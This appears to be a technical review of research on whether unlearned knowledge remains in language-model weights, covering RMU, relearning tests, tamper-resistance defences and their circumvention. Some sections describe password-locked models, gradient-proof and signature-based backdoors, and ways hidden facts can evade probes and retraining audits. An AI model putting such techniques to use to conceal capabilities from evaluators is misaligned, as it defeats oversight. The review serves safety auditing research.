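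Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can have a large effect because it can settle which of $m$ possible rules applies, which removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty. They are wrong that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be this large even if the label has little entropy, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either quantity. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit about the rule on average, though a very surprising answer can reveal more in a particular case. Their account still works for longer answers, and when the model has only a few rules to choose between. For a model that can already multiply, the example may only need to show that the user wants a number instead of an explanation.

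The shape of the EDL curve is also less clear-cut than the contrast suggests. For the 100 hidden facts, EDL per example is zero after 5 examples, 1.8 bits after 10 and 0.18 bits after 100. This rise and fall is the pattern expected from teaching, although the model already knew the facts. Someone whose smallest training set had 10 examples would see only the fall. The curve for the learnable rule has the same shape, with its peak at 60 examples.

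For skills, even a small EDL with a large improvement does not prove that the skill was in the weights. The model that Rosati and colleagues constructed could learn the removed answers in one step without holding any information about them. In the multiplication experiment, too, knowing a skill in one form made another form easy to learn. A small EDL shows that the model was close to having the ability. For safety, that may matter as much as whether it already had the ability, and *Bits That Count* proposes the measure for finding which abilities someone could easily unlock in a deployed model.

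### Counting the bits that fine-tuning writes

Another test limits how much information fine-tuning can add to the weights and measures how much performance still improves. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. A hundred 32-bit parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, enough for the answers to 1,600 four-choice questions. If such a small update led a model to answer many more independent questions correctly, knowledge of the additional answers would have to come from the original weights. The experiments used ordinary tasks, where some of the gap may come from the format of the answers, so they don't establish whether the original weights stored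 isolated facts.

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compress the update after training. They use Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores all changes in a separate, smaller set of numbers. Their behavioural rate is the size of the smallest compressed file that keeps at least 90% of the improvement when they load it back into the original model. Like EDL, it grew with the amount of distinct training material. Across seven original models fine-tuned on the same three training sets, both the rates and the ranking of the sets by rate differed. The number of bits needed for an ability thus depends on the original model as well as on the data.

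They also found that closeness in weights predicts behaviour poorly. At about one bit per number, two compression methods produced updates with nearly the same relative error, but the one with an error of 0.54 kept only 3% of the improvement, while the one with an error of 0.56 kept 86%. Some small changes in the weights affect behaviour a great deal, as Achille and colleagues' definition also implies.

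In another experiment, David and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on maths problems that had the right final answers but reasoning taken from other problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the fine-tuning update to the weights, accuracy rose to 82.9% with no further training. Most of the ability had been in the original weights, and the low score after fine-tuning came from a harmful part of the update that compression weakened.

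The rate is only an upper limit on the information in an update, because a better compression method might produce a smaller file. An upper limit is safe to use when showing that knowledge was already in the original weights, because it doesn't understate what the update could have supplied, but it is often far too high to be useful. A LoRA update for a model with seven billion weights commonly has millions of numbers, so even at one bit each it could store the answers to hundreds of thousands of four-choice facts. To rule out that the update supplied the answers, a tester would still have to keep the test facts out of the training data.

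## Why activations can be silent while the weights keep the knowledge

A single unit in one of a model's feed-forward steps shows how a fact can stay in the weights without appearing in the activations. The unit reads the vector $h$ at one position in the text and adds

$$\Delta = \max(0,\; k \cdot h - b)\; v$$

to the residual stream. The weights $k$ set the pattern that switches the unit on, $b$ is a threshold, and the weights $v$ determine what the unit writes. Suppose that $k$ matches prompts about the founding of the WHO and that $v$ raises the score of 1948. In the history where the WHO began in 1949, training would have produced a $v$ that raises 1949 instead. So $v$ holds the year, but it affects the activations only when $k \cdot h$ exceeds $b$.

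*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which feed-forward layers work in roughly this way, as a memory of keys and values. Real models spread a fact over many units. Most also use a smooth curve instead of a sharp cut-off, so a unit below its threshold can still produce a small output.

The unit can stay off without any change to $v$ because an edit has disturbed $h$, because $k$ requires something that ordinary prompts lack, or because $k$ matches words other than those in the question.

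### RMU disturbs the signal

RMU trains the model on two kinds of text, forget texts $x_f$ about the target topic and retain texts $x_r$ about other things. It minimises

$$\text{Loss} = \lVert h_\ell(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h_\ell(x_r) - h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and $h_\ell^{\text{orig}}$ is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random direction that the developer picks once, before training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it as having length one, so that $c$ alone sets the size of the target. The first term pushes the activations on forget texts towards $c\,u$, and the second keeps the activations on retain texts where they were. Peleg and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7 with $c = 20$ and $\alpha = 1200$.

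Suppose the WHO unit is in a later layer, $k$ has length one, and $b$ is 3. In the original model, $k \cdot h$ is 5 on the WHO prompt, so the unit writes $2v$. If RMU reaches its target, the unit receives $20u$ instead. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $k$, so $k \cdot u$ is typically about 1/64. The unit's input along $k$ is then about 0.3, far below the threshold, and it writes nothing. This example leaves out normalisation and everything that happens between the two layers, but it shows why a random direction works without the developer needing to know what $k$ is or which facts the model has stored.

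The loss also doesn't replace 1948 with anything. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, was meant to make the activations resemble those of someone who doesn't know the subject. Li and colleagues took the activations for a prompt telling the model it was a novice on a topic, subtracted those for a prompt telling it that it was an expert, and pushed the activations for the forget texts along the difference. RMU instead uses a random target, which doesn't represent ignorance of the subject.

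Most of the weights stay as they were. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as restricting its updates to a single layer. For CUT, Li and colleagues changed three neighbouring layers and found that this was enough, which also saved memory. In a model with 32 layers, at least 29 then keep exactly the weights they had before. Let $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ be the weights that the edit leaves alone. Whatever the edit does to the others,

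$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) \ge I(\theta_{\text{rest}};\, Y)$$

because anyone who has the whole model also has $\theta_{\text{rest}}$. If the WHO unit is in layer 20, the edit can't remove the date in Deeb and Roger's strict sense. Some facts may be in the edited layers, and for those the inequality gives no guarantee.

The disturbance is also a single response to the whole topic, and retraining on some of the removed facts can reverse this kind of broad change for the others.

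*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested one RMU model on WMDP's biology questions. The logit lens's best accuracy was 31.8%, down from 66.2% before unlearning, but brief retraining on text outside the target topic restored accuracy to 61.6%. This pattern is typical of RMU, but a newer method that combines RMU with MCU stayed near chance after retraining.

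In practice, RMU doesn't move the activations exactly to their target. The remaining error varies from question to question, and a sensitive enough decoder may be able to use that variation. This would explain why PIR still scored above chance on the RMU version of Zephyr.

### The input decides whether the model computes the fact

The two terms of RMU's loss require the same few layers to disturb the activations on one kind of text and leave them alone on another. The edited layers therefore have to detect the topic, and they disturb the activations only when they do. In other models, the opposite happens, and a fact stays out of the activations until the input meets a condition. The two-weight network with a gate is the simplest case.

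A condition keeps a fact out of the activations only if it acts before the model computes the fact. The password-locked Gemma model gave wrong answers without the password, but PIR could still recover the right answers from its activations. Training had apparently changed what the model did with the right answer without stopping the model from computing it.

Conditions can also arise unintentionally in ordinary training. Allen-Zhu and Li, who made the estimate of two bits per weight, found an example in experiments first published in September 2023. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography that always listed date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and the employer's city in that order. They drew the first five at random and independently, so none could be inferred from the others. Then they trained small language models from scratch on these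 biographies alone.

Next they fitted nearly linear probes to the last hidden layer at the word just before each fact. When a model had seen one biography per person, the probe for the employer scored about 2% at every earlier point in the text, close to the 1.5% from always guessing the most common employer. The score jumped to almost 100% at the word just before the employer's name. At that word, the score for the employer's city also rose, from 13% to 69%, although the text had not yet named the company or the city.

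Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the jump to what the model had learned to use as a key. Training did not force the model to connect the employer with the person's name, because it could predict the employer equally well from all the preceding text, as in "the person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta". In terms of the single unit, $k$ matched the combination of earlier facts, so a prompt with only the name did not switch the unit on.

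A biography prompt that gives the first four facts is an ordinary input, because it contains neither the employer nor a secret trigger. So the employer's presence in the activations depends on whether the auditor's prompts include such passages or only questions.

### Facts that questions don't evoke

Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned each of these models on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half. The original training text included everyone's biographies, and the models could predict the first token of each fact in them more than 99% of the time. But a model trained on one biography per person answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on dates of birth, at 33%, because the date always came straight after the name.

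The researchers tried models with up to 682 million weights, up to 1,350 passes through the biographies and many fine-tuning settings, and got much the same result. They also ruled out that heavy fine-tuning had overwritten the biographies, because LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, improved the test score only slightly.

The form of the training text made the difference.

| Biographies in the training text | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
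|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording, in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

When the training texts were both reworded and reordered, a probe could read all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text. Varying the order means that earlier sentences no longer predict later ones in a fixed way and only the name always comes first, so training favors attaching the facts to the name. When a separate probe could read a fact from a prompt containing only a name, the fine-tuned model could usually answer the question about that fact.

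The single-biography model still has each person's employer in its weights. It can recite the training text, and it could not have guessed so many employers, because each was chosen at random from 263 companies. It struggles with questions because the employer is stored in a form tied to one passage of text, and a question gives the model a different cue. Retraining on facts about other people didn't change that, although such retraining easily reverses a disturbance like RMU's.

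The same researchers later got similar results in experiments with up to a billion weights and 20 million people. They also report that another group confirmed the findings on Llama-7B, a model trained on ordinary web text.

The WHO date is unlikely to be affected, because the web gives it in many wordings and contexts. A fact that occurs in one document is more likely to be affected, but even that is uncertain, because varied text about some people can improve accuracy on others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them stayed the same. General text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so the added text apparently has to resemble the rare facts in form.

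### Reading concepts from the weights of small networks

All this evidence about weights is indirect, because researchers have to infer what a model has stored from how it behaves. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a limitation of RMU that its changes to the weights aren't interpretable, because the weights themselves aren't. In February 2026, Kodama and colleagues avoided this problem by studying small two-layer networks.

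They used a framework called combinatorial interpretability. The network receives a list of true-or-false variables and has to say whether they satisfy a formula such as

$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \;\vee\; (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h) \;\vee\; \dots$$

Each pair of brackets in the formula is called a clause and stands for one concept. The formula is true if all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. Neurons that the framework calls positive have clearly positive weights on the variables of one clause, or sometimes several, and push the output towards "true" when such a clause is satisfied. Negative neurons respond to stray variables that don't complete any clause, and push the output back down. One can read the code for a clause from the weights that connect its variables to these neurons.

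Kodama and colleagues then used three methods to erase one or two clauses. Gradient ascent raises the network's error on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the old one on data without the target. The researchers tuned each method on a four-clause formula until the network no longer recognised any examples of the target but still recognised the other clauses.

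Finally, they fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 steps and recorded how many steps each network took to recognise 80% of the target's examples again. The table gives the results for formulas whose clauses share no variables. A distance of 0 means the code for the clause points in its original direction, and 1 means the old and new codes are perpendicular. The step counts are medians.

| Method | Distance from the original code (positive, negative neurons) | Steps, target clause only | Steps, all clauses | Steps, other clauses only |
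|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000, 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004, 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013, 0.989 | 17 | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the code for the "erased" clause almost intact. A tiny change was enough to stop the network from recognising the clause. Fine-tuning on the other clauses often restored it, although the data contained no examples of it. Recovery was more common when the clauses shared variables. In that case, every task-vector network recovered, in a median of 6 steps, and so did 83% of the gradient-ascent networks.

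Distillation produced a different code. The distilled networks didn't recover within 60 steps, even when the fine-tuning data included the target along with everything else. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new code for the other clauses has little room for an additional one. This failure to recover is more informative about removal than the distance of about 1, because a network trained on the complete formula from a different random start might score about the same.

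The researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning restored the original code or just shook the network out of a fragile state. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the change in weights needed to get from the erased network back to the original, and $d_f$ the change that fine-tuning actually made. They split $d_f$ into one part along the line of $d_0$ and one part perpendicular to it, and calculated

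$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

A random change would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight. Across 13 kinds of formula, the averages for the target clause ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 after task-vector erasure and from 0.85 to 1.00 after gradient ascent. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to reverse the erasure and restore the original encoding.

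Random drift can't explain numbers like these, but the symmetry among a clause's variables might, and it is a simpler explanation than restoration. The variables have interchangeable roles, so training tends to raise or lower their weights together. Erasure and fine-tuning could then move the weights along the same line even in a network that had kept no trace of the original code. The fraction also has no sign, so moving further away from the original would score as high as moving back. The direct reading of the weights and the return of a clause that the fine-tuning data left out are stronger evidence for persistence.

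### From small networks to large models

The formulas in these experiments had between 16 and 64 variables, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Their method requires knowing the formula in advance, because they use the variables in each clause to find the relevant weights. We have no equivalent list of variables for the WHO date in a language model, and the model's neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. The small networks have a mild form of this problem, since one neuron can encode several clauses, but the researchers can separate the clauses because they wrote them.

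The study also compares weights with outputs, not with activations. If the code for a clause is almost unchanged, neurons in the first layer will probably still respond to the clause, and a probe on that layer might well find it. So the experiment supports the claim that small edits leave stored knowledge in place, but it doesn't give an example of a network whose knowledge a probe would miss.

The pattern seems to hold at larger scales. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers also recovered most easily when unlearning had barely changed their weights, and distillation slowed relearning in language models too. But researchers can't yet check for a particular concept by inspection in large models, as they can in small ones, so retraining tests remain the main source of evidence about the weights.

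### Whether better activation measures could close the gap

The activations may seem empty only because the usual probes are crude. No decoder can read a fact that a closed gate keeps out of the activations, but RMU leaves traces that a better measure might detect. Such a measure might also detect signs of suppression without revealing the fact itself. For instance, if the activations all pointed in one odd direction whenever a topic came up, that would suggest someone had edited the model.

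Peleg and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, which they call activation fragmentation. They take a text about a concept, such as Harry Potter, and replace the names, so that Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. They average the activations over all the words of each version and subtract:

$$\Delta v_i = h_\ell(q_i) - h_\ell(a_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the original text and $a_i$ is the version with new names. The subtraction is meant to cancel grammar and wording and leave what the model associates with the concept. These differences should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the concept and scatter if it doesn't.

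To measure the scatter, the researchers divide the texts into ten batches and compute the average direction $\hat d_b$ of each, scaled to length one. Their score $\text{AUSS}_{L_2}$ is the average squared distance between pairs of these directions:

$$\text{AUSS}_{L_2} = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between pairs. The score is 0 if all ten directions agree and 2 if they are perpendicular to one another. A related score, $\text{AUSS}_{\cos^2}$, uses squared cosines and so ignores whether two directions point the same way or opposite ways.

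The first comparison used 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about the invented authors in TOFU, in ten models. Both scores were lower for Harry Potter in all ten, by 1.203 for $\text{AUSS}_{L_2}$ and 0.686 for $\text{AUSS}_{\cos^2}$. The effect size for $\text{AUSS}_{\cos^2}$ (the difference between the averages in standard deviations) was 21.51, which is extremely large and depends on having picked the layer that best separates the two sets. At a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through each model, it was 1.65. Another analysis repeated the extraction with nine models and found an effect size of 0.49. At one common layer, two of the Qwen models had a higher $\text{AUSS}_{\cos^2}$ for Harry Potter than for TOFU.

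The comparison also changes how varied the names are, not just whether the model knows them. The Harry Potter questions repeatedly mention the same few characters and places, and the researchers replaced each name with the same substitute every time. The TOFU questions involve many different authors, each with a different substitute. The differences would probably scatter more for TOFU even in a model that knew all the authors. A simple check would be to fine-tune a model on TOFU and see whether the score on the same questions falls.

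The measure is also poorly suited to looking for a missing fact, because each text contains the question followed by its full answer. For the WHO, the model would read "1948" before the researchers recorded anything. The measure can show how a model reacts to a familiar subject, but it doesn't meet the definition of activation-level presence, which requires prompts without the answer.

### Prediction or correlation

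In the second part of the study, Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models to remove the concepts of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. They then tested what remained in four ways: giving the model worked examples in the prompt, adding a vector to its activations (steering), optimising a suffix to the prompt, and checking which texts the model assigns high probability (membership inference). The table gives rank correlations between three of their measures and the scores on these tests, over 44 or 45 models. The two entropy measures, like AUSS, are higher when the vectors spread over more directions.

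| Measure of scatter | Worked examples | Steering | Optimised suffix | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{AUSS}_{L_2}$ | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Entropy of the differences $\Delta v_i$ | −0.22 | +0.48 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Entropy of the raw activations | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.45 | +0.29 |

Only −0.51, +0.48 and +0.45 remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Each measure is related to one test. More scatter goes with less recovery from worked examples, but with more recovery from steering and suffixes. Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples need one coherent direction to build on, while the other two can use a more dispersed representation, but they say they haven't tested this. Without a tested explanation, an auditor can't tell whether high scatter is reassuring or worrying.

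The test scores are hard to interpret. After unlearning, the worked examples changed the number of right answers by at most 3 out of 25, so there was little recovery to predict. The suffix test is probably measuring something other than stored knowledge, because the original models, which had not unlearned anything, scored zero for every concept, while many unlearned models scored 100%.

The 45 models are also not independent, since they combine the same three originals and three concepts. Part of the correlation could come from the choice of concept, because Shakespeare had the lowest $\text{AUSS}_{L_2}$ in each original model before any unlearning, and worked examples also tended to help slightly more with Shakespeare. In a search of every layer that they describe as exploratory, the researchers found correlations as strong as −0.89, but this was the strongest result from 4,224 combinations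 of layer, measure and test, and it came from only 15 models.

The study found a moderate correlation between fragmentation and one of its four tests, which is too weak to support calling fragmentation a highly accurate predictor of some aspects of robustness. Leaving out any single model didn't reverse the correlation's sign, so the sign doesn't depend on one outlier, but this check doesn't show that fragmentation can predict the result for a new model. None of the four tests involves retraining the model, so the study provides no evidence about whether fragmentation predicts relearning.

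RMU would have been the most interesting case, but it hardly changed the two Llama models. In Llama 2, for instance, the $\text{AUSS}_{L_2}$ for Harry Potter went from 0.507 to 0.509, and the model's answers stayed about as accurate. In Qwen, RMU raised the $\text{AUSS}_{L_2}$ for Star Wars from 0.557 to 0.860 but lowered $\text{AUSS}_{\cos^2}$, the other measure of fragmentation, from 0.473 to 0.354. This can happen when a few of the ten directions point nearly opposite to the rest.

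Peleg and colleagues recommend the measure as a quick first check, and suggest that a disrupted geometry should give developers more confidence that the knowledge isn't merely suppressed. But RMU trains the model to disrupt its activations and leaves most of the weights alone, so a developer who took disruption as a sign of removal would be most reassured when RMU had worked as designed. To find out whether any activation measure predicts what the weights retain, researchers would have to fix the measure and the layer in advance, apply them to models from unlearning methods not used to choose them, and only then compare the scores with recovery after retraining.

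## Why retraining can fail while the weights keep the knowledge

A relearning test retrains the model with an optimiser, which repeatedly computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. If a removed fact doesn't come back, it may be gone from the weights, or something may have blocked the optimiser. Some developers block it on purpose, because a model that resists fine-tuning is safer to release even if it still contains the removed knowledge.

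### The same function with a different slope

Suppose a small model has learned when many organisations were founded, and each answer is either 1948 or 1949. It stores the answer for organisation $i$ as $s_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and outputs $w s_i$, where the weight $w$ is a gate shared by all the answers. The model names a year only if its output is at least 0.5 in absolute value, so a developer can hide every answer by setting $w$ to zero.

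A tester then runs RTT, training only $w$, on organisations other than the WHO. The error on each of them is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w s_i - s_i)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$$

because $s_i^2 = 1$. With a step size of $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance between $w$ and 1 by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, $w$ passes 0.5 after seven steps, and the model names the right year for the WHO, which the tester never supplied.

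Now suppose the developer had replaced $w$ with the product $a u$, where $a$ is a fixed number built into the model and $u$ is the weight that training adjusts. Setting $u = w/a$ gives the same outputs as before. But the error is now $\frac{1}{2}(au-1)^2$. Its curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, is $a^2$ instead of 1, and each step gives

$$w_{t+1} - 1 = (1 - \eta a^2)(w_t - 1)$$

| $a$ | Each step multiplies the distance by | $w$ after 100 steps | WHO date in the weights |
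|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 1 bit |
| 10 | −9 | Out of control | 1 bit |

When $a$ is 0.1, the gate needs almost 700 steps to reach 0.5, so a tester who stops after 100 steps sees no recovery. When $a$ is 10, $w$ jumps to 10, then to −80, then to 730, and the model alternates between the right year and the wrong one until the numbers overflow.

The rescaling is reversible, so it can't change the mutual information between the weights and the date. In this model, dividing the step size by $a^2$ is enough to restore the original sequence of values. But a large model has different curvature in different directions, so one step size can be too large for some weights and too small for others. The number of steps one optimiser needs therefore gives only an upper limit on the minimum computation required for recovery, because another procedure may need less.

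In an extreme case, gradient descent can't change a network's weights at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that any network $N$ has a counterpart $N'$ with this property that gives the same answer to every input. $N'$ consists of three copies of $N$ and a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so the gradient is zero for every weight, whatever measure of error the tester chooses. $N'$ contains everything $N$ knew, but gradient descent could not bring back a hidden fact. The construction relies on yes-or-no outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model's probabilities.

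### RepNoise

In 2024, two groups published methods for making language models resist harmful fine-tuning. Representation Noising, or RepNoise, comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*. They wanted to remove information about harmful tasks from a model's activations, so that fine-tuning would have little to restore. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift away from merely keeping a model's outputs safe. The method minimises

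$$\text{Loss} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term is the model's error on harmless text, which should stay low. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and the method applies it layer by layer. The last term subtracts the model's error on harmful text, so training favors a higher error there.

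The researchers want to reduce $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information between harmful texts $X$ and the activations $Z$ they produce. Even complete success wouldn't show what the weights contain, and the same is true of RMU. Making the activations look like noise doesn't guarantee low mutual information either. The noise term compares the activations from many texts with a set of random vectors, and the two sets can look alike while each text still has its own distinctive vector, just as encrypted messages look random but differ from one another.

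The researchers compared RepNoise with a simpler defence that had no noise term, using a Llama 2 chat model. The model with the simpler defence differed most from a harmfully fine-tuned model in the last layers, while the RepNoise model's differences were spread more evenly. The logit lens showed that RepNoise made harmful text less probable throughout the model, while the simpler defence did so mainly near the end. A linear probe that classified texts as harmful or harmless was also less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. But the probe identifies a kind of text, so its lower accuracy is weak evidence of whether particular answers remain.

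Freezing the first ten layers while applying the defence left the model with an average harmfulness score of 0.73 after one fine-tuning run. The score was 0.08 when every layer could change, and 0.47 for the undefended model. The defence evidently depends on changes to the early layers.

Another comparison suggests that RepNoise obstructs learning as well as, or instead of, removing information. After six fine-tuning runs on harmful questions and answers, the RepNoise model's scores were between 0.08 and 0.13, while those of a language model with random weights were between 0.46 and 0.86. The random model started with no knowledge, so missing knowledge can't explain why the RepNoise model learned so much less from the same examples. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues consider the random model a poor control because fine-tuning on enough examples teaches it to mimic harmful text. That ability makes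 it useful for this comparison, because the RepNoise model didn't learn even to mimic the text.

The researchers reported that other fine-tuning settings or more data could defeat the defence, and that it failed against a different set of harmful questions. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a RepNoise model its developers had supplied. They split the data into parts with little overlap and searched more widely for suitable settings than they had for other methods. Accuracy on the held-out part rose as high as when they fine-tuned the original model. Answering questions of this kind is partly a general habit, so the result is better evidence that RTT overcame the defence than that the weights had stored particular facts.

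### TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains a model against simulated attackers. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who has the weights but much less computing power than it took to train the model. They first apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. Then they repeatedly simulate fine-tuning attacks, measure how well the safeguard survives, and adjust the weights from before the attack so that it survives better next time. The objective is

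$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\text{Loss}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ are the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low when the safeguard has survived, and the second is low when the model still handles other text well and its activations on that text stay close to their starting values.

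Training can lower the first loss by removing the knowledge or by blocking the paths that the simulated attackers take. The objective doesn't favour either, because it doesn't measure how much knowledge remains in the weights.

While developing the method, the researchers tracked the simulated attacker's error during fine-tuning. When they trained the model to make this error as large as possible, it learned to make the error very large for the first few steps, but the error soon fell. A relearning test that stopped after those steps would have shown strong resistance. The researchers got better results by training the model to spread its predictions evenly over many possible words, which eventually kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated run. These curves show how well the obstacle works against the simulated attackers, but not whether the weights still hold the knowledge.

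Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, some of which they had not used in training, and reported resistance for hundreds of steps. They also found that RepNoise was not robust in their tests. But Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper reports a type of fine-tuning that defeats the method.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retested both methods and several others. They fine-tuned protected language models until the models scored over 60% on WMDP's biology questions. No earlier method prevented this once they varied the fine-tuning settings. The TAR model passed 60% in four of five configurations, but in the other its accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7%. Someone who had tried only that configuration might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

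Passing 60% doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had read almost nothing on the topic, also passed 60% in one configuration, so the fine-tuning evidently teaches some of the answers. The filtered model took about 126 steps in that configuration, compared with 66 for TAR and 33 for RepNoise. The faster recovery of TAR and RepNoise is consistent with leftover knowledge, but the filtered model also differed from them in architecture and training history.

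### Making all fine-tuning slow

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain resistance of this kind through the speed of optimisation. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

steps. Here $\theta_0$ are the released weights, $\theta_*$ are the weights the attacker wants to reach, and $L$ is a limit on the curvature. A developer could therefore slow an attacker by increasing the distance or the curvature. Siddiqui and colleagues increased distance from the original weights in image classifiers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider distance less promising for large pretrained models, because these usually start close to good weights for a new task.

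Their own method, SpecDef, increases the curvature by multiplying the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large number $\alpha$. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. As in the earlier rescaling, SpecDef then adds a layer that reverses the change, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Even when $\alpha$ was a billion, scores on general tests changed by about one percentage point at most.

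The researchers applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had unlearned biology with a method called ELM. Without SpecDef, retraining brought the model's accuracy above 60% in every configuration they tried. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run became unstable within about ten steps, and accuracy ended near or below chance. Three optimisers that account for the shape of the loss also failed once $\alpha$ was large enough. Since SpecDef is reversible, the weights still contained as much about biology as they did before it was applied. A tester who saw several good optimisers fail could therefore still be wrong to conclude that the knowledge was missing.

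This kind of protection has provable limits. Under standard assumptions about a network's components, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged. An attacker who understands the method can undo such changes by making the model larger. If $M$ is the largest stretching factor in the network, the attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ with a number of weights that grows only in proportion to $k$. In an experiment with a small model, the attacker needed about four times as many weights when the defender's multiplier $\alpha$ was 100,000, and only ten times as many when it was 10 million.

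Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that slowing optimisation can help prevent accidental damage to safeguards but can't guarantee security against a capable attacker. They extend this to any method that works by lengthening fine-tuning. The broader claim relies on their judgement that alternatives, such as trapping the optimiser at a point with high error, are impractical.

### Facts behind separate gates

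Retraining can also fail when the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose each organisation in the small model has its own gate $w_i$, and the developer closes all of them. The error on T is then

$$\sum_{i \in T} \tfrac{1}{2}(w_i - 1)^2$$

The WHO's gate doesn't appear in this sum, so its gradient is zero. Retraining on T opens every gate in T and leaves the WHO's closed, whatever the step size or number of steps. Deeb and Roger describe this case, in which a method hides each fact in a different part of the model.

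A model can hide selected facts without hiding each one separately. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers, the birthdays that the model withheld came back after RTT, so the way it hid them must have had something in common across people, even though from the outside it looked specific to each person.

In the small model, someone could still find each $s_i$ by reading the weights. That isn't yet possible in a large language model, so a tester who suspects separate gates may have no good alternative to RTT.

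### Facts behind a password

Roger describes a case in which activation tests and retraining would both fail. Suppose a model recalls a set of dates only when the prompt contains a secret password, and its developer has made it resist fine-tuning. Ordinary prompts don't contain the password, so a probe finds nothing. Retraining on some of the dates doesn't bring back the others. RTT would indicate that the dates were absent, although anyone with the password could obtain them immediately.

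Without the resistance to fine-tuning, retraining on some of the locked dates would probably teach the model to answer without the password, and it might then answer about the other dates too. Roger thinks RTT is usable in practice because existing forms of resistance tend to fail when testers vary their approach. If developers ever made resistance last, he would worry even about a model without a password, because the same technique could have left the facts in its weights and the failure to extract them would no longer be reassuring.

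Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown how to build something similar with digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't feasibly forge one. Their modified classifier checks every input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever answer the signed message specifies, and otherwise it behaves like the original. They proved that every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

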